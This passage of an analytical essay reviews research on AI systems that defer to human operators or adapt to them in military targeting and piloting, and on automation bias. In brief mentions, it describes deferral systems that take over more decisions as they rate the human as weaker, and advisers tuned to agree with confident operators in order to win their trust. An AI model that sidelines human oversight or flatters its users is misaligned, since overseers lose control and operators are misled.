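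Nobody knows the true probabilities in the rule, so the machine has to learn from past cases that an expert has also judged. Mozannar and Sontag proposed a training method that has since become standard. It adds "defer" to the machine's list of possible answers, and training reduces this penalty:

*L* = −log *p*<sub>*y*</sub>(*x*) − **1**[*h* = *y*] log *p*<sub>defer</sub>(*x*)

The machine divides a total of 1 among its possible answers, including "defer". The first term rewards it for giving a large share to the correct label. The second rewards it for giving a large share to "defer", but only if the expert was right. With enough data, the share for "defer" becomes proportional to the expert's chance of being right, and each label's share to that label's probability, so choosing the answer with the largest share applies the rule.

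The standard method assumes the expert's reliability is constant. Mou and colleagues replace the left side of the rule with the expert's chance of being right at that moment. One version estimates this chance partly from whether the expert's recent answers were correct. They tested the system on small photographs with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators. For the annotator with the sharpest decline, the team's accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7%. For the other two, it rose by about two points and one point. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar results, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

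Most of the improvement came from the typical pattern of decline that the system had learned in training. When the researchers withheld feedback on whether the expert had been right, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. This is encouraging for combat, where such feedback is scarce, but only if soldiers tire on the same schedule as the people in the training data. The learned pattern would not fit a soldier who arrives after two sleepless nights.

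The system also learns about an expert only from the cases it hands over, so if it seldom defers to someone, it can't tell when that person has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to gather feedback. With live targets, that would mean giving some decisions to the person the system rates as the worse judge. Testing the person on practice images with known answers would be safer. Mou and colleagues also warn that the system takes over more cases as its estimate of the expert falls, which weakens human oversight if the system is wrong. They want experts to remain able to override it.

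### FALCON and the cost of each decision

Each case that a system sends to a person tires that person slightly. If the system decides whether to send each case without regard to later ones, it may use the operator's most alert hour on vehicles that it could have classified almost as well itself. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) designed a system called FALCON to plan ahead for this fatigue.

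FALCON treats the work as a constrained Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the current state and the action determine the reward and the chances of each next state. FALCON's state consists of the current image and the number of images the person has judged so far. Its two possible actions are giving the image to the person, which raises the count by one, or to the machine. A correct answer from either earns a reward.

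The constraint sets upper and lower limits on the person's share of the work. For example, the designer might require the person to judge between 55% and 65% of the images. During training, one penalty grows whenever the share exceeds the upper limit, and another whenever it falls below the lower limit. For a military user, the lower limit may matter more, because without it the system could stop consulting a tired operator altogether.

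To train FALCON, Zhang and colleagues simulated people who first warm up and then tire. Applied to a session of 200 images, one of their example curves starts at 80% accuracy and peaks at 95% after five images. From then on, accuracy after *n* images is

*w*(*n*) = 0.50 + 0.45 ÷ (1 + e<sup>0.09(*n* − 100)</sup>)

This simulated person is still right 72.5% of the time after 100 images, but after about 108 their accuracy falls below 65%, which was roughly the machine's accuracy in the main test, sorting photographs into 100 classes. A planner should therefore use the person's first hundred or so judgements on the images where they help most.

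FALCON beat the best competing method on all four image collections, by 0.9 to 3.0 points on a score that averages accuracy over different divisions of the work. When the simulated people tired quickly and every method had trained on that pattern, FALCON led by five points. When they stayed accurate throughout, dividing the work was no better than giving all of it to one side. FALCON also beat the other methods when the simulated person followed a decline recorded in real mammogram readers, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings.

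The model of fatigue is crude. It treats every image as equally tiring and allows for no recovery during a session. Its count of images also starts at zero, so a soldier who comes on duty exhausted is treated as fresh. Zhang and colleagues trained FALCON on a wide range of fatigue curves so that it would work with new people. As a result, it compensates for how people generally tire rather than how a particular soldier does.

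### Operators the machine does not know

Units rotate, and replacement operators arrive without a long record of decisions. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) trains one model for a whole population of experts. For each new expert, the model receives a few past cases, each with the true label and the label the expert gave. It compresses these cases into a numerical description of the expert and uses it to predict whether the expert will be right about the next case.

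With about 50 labelled cases per expert, the system came close to the results of one trained on every expert's complete set of answers. With 100 per expert, the team classified about 89% of one set of photographs correctly, compared with 76.3% for the machine alone. Half of the experts in the evaluation were new to the system.

All of the experts were artificial, however. Each was always right on certain classes of picture and always wrong on the rest, whereas a soldier might usually recognise a launcher but miss one at dusk. Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent errors among the first few labels can badly harm the method. When they made the experts weak, so that each knew only two of the ten classes, the system still deferred to experts it should have overruled, and the team did worse than the machine alone, by 0.9 points with one version of the system and 3.6 with another.

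*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids retraining. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer. If the set is ambiguous, the system sends the case to the expert who seems best suited to resolve it, based on a small assessment of each person. For example, a vehicle that could be a fuel truck or a launcher would go to whoever is best at telling those two apart. When data were scarce, this method matched or beat trained systems while needing up to 91.3% fewer labels from experts. The paper leaves experts whose performance changes over time for future work, so a tired specialist would keep receiving the hard cases.

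### Agreeing with people or correcting them

An operator who makes the final decision can ignore good advice. Whether people accept advice depends partly on how often the machine has contradicted them, especially when they felt sure. The machine earns trust by agreeing with people, even though it improves their decisions only when it corrects them.

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) builds this into a mathematical model. In the model, people always keep their own judgement when they feel sure. When they feel unsure, they follow the machine with a probability equal to the share of their "sure" cases on which it agrees with them.

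Suppose an operator is right about half of the vehicles they are unsure about, and the machine is right about 80% of them. If the machine agrees with the operator on 90% of the sure cases, the operator follows its advice on 90% of the unsure ones and gets 77% of them right. If the machine agrees on only 60% of the sure cases, the operator follows its advice on 60% of the unsure ones and gets 68% right. The extra disagreements on sure cases do no good, because the operator ignores them. But if the machine also agreed with the operator on every unsure case, the operator would still get only 50% of those right.

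A single model has to compromise between the two aims. Amin and colleagues prove that, when the aims conflict, each further gain in agreement reduces accuracy on the unsure cases by a larger amount as the model approaches its best possible agreement. They propose switching between two models. One learns to reproduce people's own answers where people tend to be confident, and the other learns the correct answers where people tend to be unsure. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it does not have to measure the operator's confidence.

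The researchers tested the proposal on photographs of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. Team accuracy was 75.1% with the two models, 70.9% with the best single model and 69.1% with an ordinary model. People alone scored 65.1%. However, the researchers simulated the team decisions, using real annotators' error patterns and assuming that people trust advice in the way their model describes. The test therefore shows how well switching works if that description is right, but real people sometimes change their minds even when they feel sure.

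For targeting, the worst case is an operator who is confident and wrong. If A is certain that a farm truck is a launcher, a model trained to reproduce such judgements will probably agree. The mathematics partly reflects this danger, because the guaranteed advantage of using two models shrinks to zero as the accuracy of people's confident judgements falls to chance.

Agreement from the imitating model also adds no independent evidence. If the machine only repeats A's judgement, the probability that the vehicle is hostile is 43%, the same as from A's report alone. For B it is 82%. A system that used this agreement in the earlier formula would report 75% for A and 95% for B, and would recommend a strike on B's word alone. To prevent this, the console could record which model produced each piece of advice and leave the imitating model's advice out of its calculations. The operator would then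 see the machine agree without the probability changing, which might undo some of the trust that the agreement was meant to build.

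## Do operator-adaptive systems work, and are any in use?

Amin and colleagues tested their switching method on simulated people. Trials with real operators are harder to design, because almost any competent help is better than none. To show that adapting the help makes a difference, researchers have to compare adaptive help with the same help left on all the time or switched on at random. They also have to compare settings based on the individual with settings based on a group to show that differences between operators matter. Most trials lack at least one of these comparisons, and most have adapted only to the operator's momentary state.

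### Laboratory experiments with drones

Some of the most favourable results come from experiments in which people supervised simulated drones. In *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding* (2007), Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell used a neural network to detect high and low mental workload from operators' bodily signals as they worked. When the network detected high workload, the system helped them. Operators performed better with this help than without it, and they improved more than when help came at random, so the timing of the help contributed to the improvement.

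Wilson and Russell also compared two ways of setting the difficulty level that triggered the help, one based on the individual operator and the other on the group's average. The individual setting produced the larger improvement. This is some of the best military evidence for adapting to a lasting trait, because the setting reflected how much each person could handle. But it was a single threshold measured in a laboratory, which is far simpler than a record of habits built up over months of service.

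In an earlier dissertation, *Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles*, Russell reported that aiding the operator increased mission effectiveness by 67%. That figure measures the benefit of the aid, so it doesn't show how much came from adapting the aid to the operator's state.

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, triggered automated help without bodily sensors. Their volunteers ran a simulated reconnaissance mission with one air vehicle and one ground vehicle. They had to identify targets, steer the ground vehicle around obstacles, answer radio calls and notice when a symbol on the map moved. People are bad at this last task. In an experiment the paper cites, detection of changes on a military map display fell from 79% to 37% when something distracting happened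 at the same time.

In the main experiment, operators did everything by hand, had software that recognised targets for them throughout, or had that software only when they were missing too many changes on the map. Both forms of automation improved change detection and situation awareness and reduced workload. The adaptive form did significantly better than constant automation on change detection and workload. The software took over target recognition and never pointed out changes on the map, so it presumably helped operators detect them by freeing their attention.

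This is a fair test of adaptation to momentary performance because the comparison was with the same software left on. It is less informative about soldiers, since the missions lasted about five minutes and the preliminary experiment that set the difficulty used 16 paid volunteers aged 18 to 26. An operator at the end of a night shift might miss changes because of tiredness, and if the software then took over target recognition, the operator might have too little to do to stay awake.

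Short experiments could also miss a benefit, because an operator might need several sessions to get used to help that switches on and off. *Performance Enhancement* measured a system adapting to its operator, but operators adapt to systems too. *Coadaptive Aiding and Automation Enhance Operator Performance* examines designs that allow for both kinds of adaptation, on the reasoning that brain activity is malleable and can serve as a continuous input.

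Civilian robotics has gone further in adapting to people's lasting habits. The robot in *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) learns over repeated rounds of work how a person moves and how long they take, then plans its own movements around them. In a simulated fetching game with four types of person, the full system found better plans than a version that learned only where people move for three of the types, and better plans than a version that learned only their timing for two. It matched them for the rest. Each trial gave the robot 16 rounds with one simulated person who stayed the same type throughout, so the trials did not test how well it adapts when people speed up, get bored or change their minds, as real people do.

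*Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) did use real people, who rated an agent that drew on physiological data and learned user patterns above two alternatives on trust, workload and how smoothly the work went. Such ratings matter because people may switch off a system they dislike, but two recent trials with pilots show that ratings are a poor substitute for measuring performance.

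### Simulators: popular with pilots, but no better

The Dutch trial tested whether brain signals could set the difficulty of flight training. Fifteen Royal Netherlands Air Force pilots flew a virtual training aircraft while wearing caps that recorded their brain activity (van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues, *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System*, 2025). Half of them had no more than 35 hours of flight experience.

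After each two-minute flight, software classified the pilot's workload as high or low. The next flight was one level easier if the workload was high and one level harder if it was low. The five levels ran from clear weather through mist, fog and a failed instrument to a sloping bank of cloud that looked like the horizon. Each pilot flew five flights this way, starting at the middle level, and five in a fixed order from easiest to hardest.

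Performance did not improve. The two versions did not differ significantly in how accurately the pilots flew, or in workload, engagement or simulator sickness.

One likely reason is that the software misjudged these pilots' workload. The researchers had trained it on six other pilots, whose extra workload came from a listening task, whereas the 15 new pilots had to cope with bad visibility. For five of the 15, the software gave the same workload rating after every flight, whatever the difficulty. A pilot it always rated as underloaded would move up to the hardest level and stay there. Van Weelden and colleagues recommend a short calibration for each pilot, which would make the system more tailored to the individual than the one they tested.

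The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit. It measured how well pilots flew during the training flights, not afterwards, and effective training can make people perform worse while they practise. The result is therefore weak evidence against adaptive training in general, but it does not support buying this version.

None of the pilots noticed that the training was adapting to them. After the experimenter explained it, ten of the 15 said they preferred the adaptive version. If each pilot had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would happen about 30% of the time. One pilot liked the adaptive version because it was unpredictable, like real flying. A random order would also be unpredictable, and Van Weelden and colleagues suggest including one in future trials.

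*AdaptiveCoPilot* compared adaptive guidance with guidance in a randomly chosen form and with the checklist alone. Eight licensed pilots, five of them recreational flyers, used all three in virtual reality while working through nine procedures from a Black Hawk helicopter's preflight checklist. In the adaptive version, a language model adjusted the guidance to the pilot's brain activity. An overloaded pilot might get only a ghostly hand pointing at the next switch, while an underloaded one also got speech and text.

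The paper's abstract reports shorter completion times with the adaptive guidance, but the differences were not statistically significant. Pilots made about a third fewer errors with the checklist alone than with the adaptive guidance, and this difference was significant. Adaptive and random guidance produced similar numbers of errors. The researchers suggest that guidance may have made pilots complacent, whereas working from the checklist forced them to concentrate.

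The brain readings were more favourable. The software classed the pilots' working memory as optimal more often with adaptive guidance than in either other condition. Random guidance did better than adaptive guidance for perception, and there was no difference for attention. But the same software also steered the guidance. The readings show that the guidance changed what the software measured, but the error counts don't suggest that this made anyone better at the checklist. One pilot nevertheless said that the system "knew exactly when to give me the next step".

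A third simulator study had better results. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (2026), Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues had people fly a simulated Rafale fighter, strike ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles. The work came from the French company Thales, a French air force research centre and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Mission performance averaged 64% with no assistance, 81% with a simple autopilot the pilot could switch on, and 89% when an AI recommended taking over and the pilot accepted or refused. The share of missed strikes fell from 33% to 12.5% to 8% across the same three conditions.

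About two-thirds of the improvement in mission performance came with the simple autopilot, which did not itself adapt to the pilot's state. The AI could also fly the aircraft to its next goal, so it differed from the autopilot in its capabilities as well as in when it offered help. Practice may explain part of the remaining improvement. The mission stayed the same apart from details such as call signs, and if participants flew the sessions in the order the paper lists, they always flew with the AI last. The averages in this pilot study are consistent with as few as eight flights in each condition.

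Participants wore sensors that recorded their heart rate, breathing and brain activity. Paul and colleagues describe the sensors as a way to measure how people reacted to each arrangement, not as the trigger for the AI's recommendations. The study supports giving pilots help they can refuse, but it offers little evidence about tailoring that help to the individual.

### Forty years of flight tests

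The US military has funded cockpit assistants that adapt to their users since the 1980s. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) recounts this history. Miller had worked on most of the assistants it describes, and Dorneich on a later programme with similar aims. The first big programme was Pilot's Associate, a US Air Force and DARPA project. Two industrial teams with about $40 million each built assistants for single-seat fighters, and by 1991 both had completed a full simulated mission.

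The US Army then spent nearly $80 million on the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate for attack and scout helicopters. The program ended in 1999 with a year of tests in a modified Apache. The assistant went through more than 90 flight tests in all, probably more than any other adaptive military assistant.

These assistants deduced what the crew were trying to do from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities. They could then rearrange displays, recommend a plan or, if the crew allowed it, operate some of the aircraft's systems. Miller and Dorneich write that associate systems improved performance and reduced workload. But the software adapted to the crew's current intentions, so it would have responded in much the same way to any two pilots doing the same thing on the same mission.

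Designers often discussed learning each pilot's habits, but few had the money to try. One exception, a learning project from the early 1990s, acquired new plans from examples of pilots' behavior. Miller and Dorneich report that people in the field expected adaptation to individuals to be among the most valuable uses of learning, but say this was "yet to be tested".

Pilots were often unwilling to use an associate in realistic conditions unless they could control or override it. The helicopter version therefore let the crew correct what it had inferred about their intentions. They could in effect tell it that they did not plan to attack and that it should stop helping them do so. Miller and Dorneich found little of this kind of exchange in the next programme.

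That programme was Augmented Cognition, which DARPA funded in the 2000s and which produced the Communications Scheduler. Its researchers used body and brain sensors to detect overload, and mostly changed what people saw or heard instead of operating equipment for them. They also took the sensors outdoors. According to AFCEA's *Army Uses Advanced Systems to Understand What Soldiers Know*, officials at the Aberdeen Test Center evaluated whether wearable sensors could assess soldiers' mental states on a battlefield, with soldiers from the North Carolina National Guard taking part. This tested the sensing but not the help it triggers, which can come too late or hide the wrong message even when the sensors work well.

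Boeing and the US Army used ideas from the helicopter associate in Future Combat Systems, a huge modernisation programme that the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. German research on cockpit assistants continued for decades, and Axel Schulte, who took part in it, later worked with Brand on the simulated helicopter crew member. Miller and Dorneich count more than 15 major associate programmes in at least five countries, at a cost of at least $240 million. Without published tests that separate individual adaptation from other kinds of help, these programmes provide little evidence about whether fitting a machine to a particular pilot helps.

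The recent Stanford trial will not settle whether operator-adaptive systems work either. *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Stanford Report, 2026) describes how 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet through two scenarios, once with an AI assistant and once without. The researchers wanted to know how the assistant affected workload, decisions and the diagnosis of confusing faults. They were still analysing the results in January 2026, and no paper reporting them appears to be public.

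The assistant runs on an iPad and searches checklists and manuals so that pilots don't have to do so by hand. An earlier system from the same laboratory, described in *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025), used live flight data, the weather and aircraft documents to tailor advice to the situation in a flight simulator. For such a system, a nervous student and a veteran with the same engine fault in the same weather would be in the same situation. If the Learjet pilots turn out to have done better with the assistant, that will support the value of finding information quickly. It could also weaken the case for profiling, because a tool that uses no information about the pilot is cheaper and raises fewer questions about privacy.

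Civil aviation has reached a similar stage. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) announced the first crewed flights of a digital co-pilot intended to reduce workload, including flights with simulated emergencies. The flights show that the system can operate in an aircraft, but showing that it reduces workload requires a comparison with flights without it.

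### Does the team beat its best member?

Most of these trials test whether people do better with a machine than without one. A commander might also ask whether the machine would do better without the person. In the earlier example, Operator A judged 74% of vehicles correctly and the machine 80%. If the two together scored 78%, the machine would have helped A, but the team would be less accurate than the machine alone.

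Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to do worse when the task was making a decision and better when it was creating something. Combining the two usually helped when people were better than the AI and usually hurt when the AI was better.

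This is a problem for compensation, which is meant for people whose judgement is weaker than the machine's on some part of the job, because that is where teams most often fell short of the machine. The experiments were about AI in general, and a system that could detect when its operator was weak might avoid some of the losses. The tests of learning to defer found such gains, though mostly with simulated experts. The AI in the pooled experiments is also several years old. Better machines will outperform people on more tasks, so more teams could perform worse than the machine alone unless systems get better at using people where people have an advantage.

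In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer AI models involve people at the right moments. A model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the team won when either figure reached the target. On every turn, the model could move its own figure, ask the person to move in a specific direction, or hand over the turn without advice. The researchers varied whose figure started closer to the target.

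Three models that could solve such mazes alone, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, usually chose well. They made the first move themselves in at least 95% of games when the person had no head start, and involved the person in about 80% of first moves when the person was closer. Command R, a weaker model that solved only 22% of mazes alone, showed no such pattern. It involved the person in 42.5% of first moves when the person was closer and in 55% when it and the person were equally far away.

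How often a machine consults its operator is therefore a bad measure of teamwork. Command R consulted the person fairly often, but not because the person was well placed to help. The capable models consulted people less often and at better times, although they still ignored a better-placed partner in roughly one game in five.

The person's advantage in these games came from their position. The model could see the whole maze, while the person could see only a small part of it, and whenever a model gave up its first move, it recommended a direction. By contrast, an operator who is better than the machine at recognising a camouflaged launcher has an advantage that a map doesn't show, so the machine would have to learn about it from past decisions. The experiment was also small, with a five-by-five grid and four of the paper's authors as the human players.

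### Is anyone using one in combat?

No armed force appears to have published combat results for a system that profiles its individual operators. The public information consists of prototypes, trials and announcements, and the announcements often describe hoped-for benefits as if they had already been achieved.

The American company Lockheed Martin built a prototype operator-adaptive interface that used physiological data to estimate workload. FlightGlobal reported that it could allow operators to launch and track 25% more drones at once with no increase in errors, but Lockheed had not yet given the planned demonstration at the time of the report. The DARPA programme that had grown out of Augmented Cognition funded the work.

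The F-22 fighter may be the closest thing to a fielded descendant of the early assistants. Miller and Dorneich, relying on the contractor ISX, wrote in 2006 that work was under way to build associate technology into the aircraft. That technology could equally be software that models the pilot or software that combines sensor data. They called Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paper clip that offered unwanted help with writing letters, the most fully deployed associate system.

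In July 2026, the US Army tested COA-GPT, which drafts and compares battle plans, with soldiers at Fort Irwin in California. Nothing in the Army Research Laboratory's announcement, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), suggests that the software learns the habits of the officer using it. Developers use soldiers' feedback to improve it for everyone. The announcement says COA-GPT could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but gives no measurements from the exercise.

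*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) proposes a system that continually adjusts its autonomy to the mission and the operator's preferences. The paper applies this to proportionality assessments, in which a commander weighs expected harm to civilians against military advantage. Its evidence that the approach works comes from a computer model of the team. In practice, an operator might prefer more automation because they are tired.

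There is no good public evidence that Ukrainian, Israeli or Chinese forces use systems that adapt to individual operators. The AI best known from the wars in Ukraine and Gaza finds, ranks or follows targets, and public accounts of it focus on how it uses information about the enemy. VIPR, an American AI copilot designed to track its pilot's intentions, is publicly known only from simulation.

An army could already be using an operator-adaptive system in secret. An operator profile is only software and data, so it is easier to keep secret than a new missile or aircraft. The army could add one to an existing drone console in a routine update, and the console would look the same to outsiders and perhaps to the operator.

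## Do soldiers rely on machine advice too much or too little?

The harm a mistaken or hidden profile can do depends on how readily operators accept the machine's advice. An operator who checks all of the advice will catch some of the machine's errors, while one who ignores it all gets no benefit from even a perfect profile. In recent experiments, military personnel deferred to machines less than many lawyers and ethicists had expected, although civilians in earlier experiments deferred to advice that was no better than a coin toss. None of these experiments tailored the advice to the individual, so they show only how people respond to machine advice in general.

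### Telling bias from reasonable trust

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. Firing at a bus because the software has labelled it a launcher is an error of commission. The drone operator who let an attack continue because the console had kept a report off the screen made an error of omission.

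Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as trusting bad advice. Flawed automation contributed to three deaths in the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, but Kahn and her co-authors also cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say that the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

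Sensible trust in a good adviser sometimes leads to mistakes, so following wrong advice does not by itself show bias. Many experimenters therefore ask people for a first answer, show them the machine's advice and then let them revise their answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results into four outcomes. When the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and changing it is over-reliance. When the first answer is wrong and the advice is right, changing the answer is correct reliance on the AI and keeping it is incorrect self-reliance. When the first answer and the advice agree, the result doesn't show whether the person relied on the advice, because they might have kept their answer anyway.

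*Adjust for Trust* measures reliance with two rates, using only cases in which the person and the machine disagreed at first. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that the person switched to, and under-reliance is the share of correct ones that the person refused. Someone who always switches scores 100% on over-reliance and zero on under-reliance, and someone who never switches scores the reverse, so scoring low on both requires telling good advice from bad.

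### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment in May 2025 with 236 of the 529 cadets on a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who were 25 or under and had attended university. This comparison group came from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

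Both groups had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with obscured pictures and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and decided at random whether the advice would be right.

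Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

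Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to how often the public switched. The advice was equally likely to be right under either description, so the cadets were responding to a label, although Kahn and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of well-founded confidence. If an army's label for a system were out of date, people who had learned to heed such labels could be the most misled.

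The researchers favor training as the explanation. West Point teaches every cadet about AI and high-stakes decision-making, and the cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI. They were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but less likely to think it is more accurate than people.

Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove this explanation, and their own figures cast some doubt on it. Neither background in AI nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis accounted for which group a person belonged to. The cadets also answered the survey three years after the public did. They were better at the task too, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%, and people who are almost guessing have good reason to take advice. Practice scores did not explain the gap statistically, but other differences between cadets and civilians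 might. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz said the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Kahn and colleagues recorded algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's. These figures probably exaggerate distrust. Only about half of the rounds came with correct advice, so the cadets kept their first answer in nearly nine out of ten of those rounds. Given how well they had done in practice, many had probably already given the correct answer and agreed with the AI. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

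### A replica of an Israeli targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, provides better evidence of aversion. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting aid and tested its effect on combat decisions. Two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

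In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) explains that participants in one study were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The comparison with human officers is important because someone may hesitate to approve a strike that could kill civilians without being averse to algorithms. More detailed information eliminated the gap. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

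A difference in approval rates does not show which group made better decisions. If the participants trusted human officers too much, their greater caution towards the machine may have been closer to the right level. They could also have trusted both sources too much. Finding out would require an experiment that includes recommendations known to be wrong.

Even a sceptical officer can approve many more strikes if a machine proposes enough of them. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. An officer who rejected nine in ten of its proposals would still approve more than 1,800 a year. Orders can also matter more than personal bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation causes the resulting errors, however sceptical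 its operators are.

### Labels that trainee officers ignored

In an Australian experiment, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*) showed trainee officers short film clips and asked them to act as the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon. A person came into view and produced a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the trainee had to shoot or hold fire. Some clips had labels on the picture, either right or wrong, that imitated those of vision AI, software that detects and names objects on a screen.

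In the first round, with 54 trainees, the labels had no significant effect on whether they made the correct decision. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they blurred it for another 27 trainees. The labels still had no significant effect.

The trainees made enough mistakes that they could have used help. In clear footage of a figure in military clothing, their estimated chance of a correct decision fell from 94% when the figure held a rifle to 32% when it held an oddly shaped camera, which featured in one series of clips. Those estimates are for clips with wrong labels, but correct labels made no measurable difference.

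The second round had only 27 people, so it could easily have missed a real effect. For blurred clips of the rifle, the researchers' model estimated accuracy at 87% with wrong labels and 70% with no labels, yet the difference was not statistically significant.

Many trainees reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. The errors were deliberate and often easy to see, so the experiment had in effect taught them to ignore the machine. Yet they also said that the wrong labels had affected them negatively in 45% of the mislabelled blurred clips. People's accounts of their own reliance can be misleading. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, cites research in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as AI advice, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. Surveys of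 soldiers' willingness to work with AI, such as the one in Brookings' *Trust but verify*, therefore cannot show what soldiers would do at a console.

### Civilians who followed a random robot

The most striking evidence of over-reliance is older and comes from civilians. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission with 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify the missing symbol from memory. After a robot gave its assessment, they could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

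The robot agreed or disagreed at random, though participants did not know this. Their first answers were right 72% of the time in the laboratory and 65% online. When the robot disagreed, they changed their identification in 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online, and their final answers were right 54% and 41% of the time. They also grew more confident when the robot agreed with them.

Changing an answer was sometimes reasonable, given what participants believed. The online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Suppose someone is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is independently right 80% of the time. When the two disagree, that person should expect their own answer to be right only about 39% of the time, so switching makes sense. The mistake was believing without evidence that the robot was competent, even though it had introduced itself as fallible.

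Holbrook and colleagues write that their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats, and they call for tests with trained personnel. The experiment shows how far people may defer to a machine when they have nothing to check it against, but not how often a trained analyst would do so.

### Why the results conflict

How easily people could check the advice explains much of the conflict between the findings. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol, whereas the Australian trainees could watch the person with the weapon for up to 20 seconds. In Holbrook's laboratory experiment, people who kept their answers had been more confident at the start (66 out of 100) than those who changed them (49). Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched more often in difficult rounds, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites several studies that link over-reliance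 to harder tasks. A soldier may therefore rely most on the machine at dusk or in smoke, when its camera is also likely to perform worst.

People also need to find out that a machine is wrong before they can lower their trust in it. The Australian trainees could see some of the errors, but Holbrook's participants never learned whether anyone had been right. Such feedback is scarce in combat, so soldiers may often be in the same position as Holbrook's participants.

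High stakes do not always make people wary of machine advice. The Israeli personnel became more averse to the machine as expected civilian harm rose, but Holbrook's participants deferred to it even after seeing pictures of children. One reason may be that Holbrook's instructions said sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice. Even so, participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

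Time pressure and the order of advice and answer explain less than one might expect. Horowitz and Kahn treat it as well established that tight deadlines increase automation bias, but Holbrook's participants deferred heavily with no time limit, while the West Point cadets had only seconds and seldom switched their answers. Both experiments asked for a first answer before giving advice, so the order cannot explain the difference between them. Order may still matter at a real console that shows the machine's label first. In the Australian study, the labels appeared with the picture and had little effect, but the trainees could see for themselves what the picture showed.

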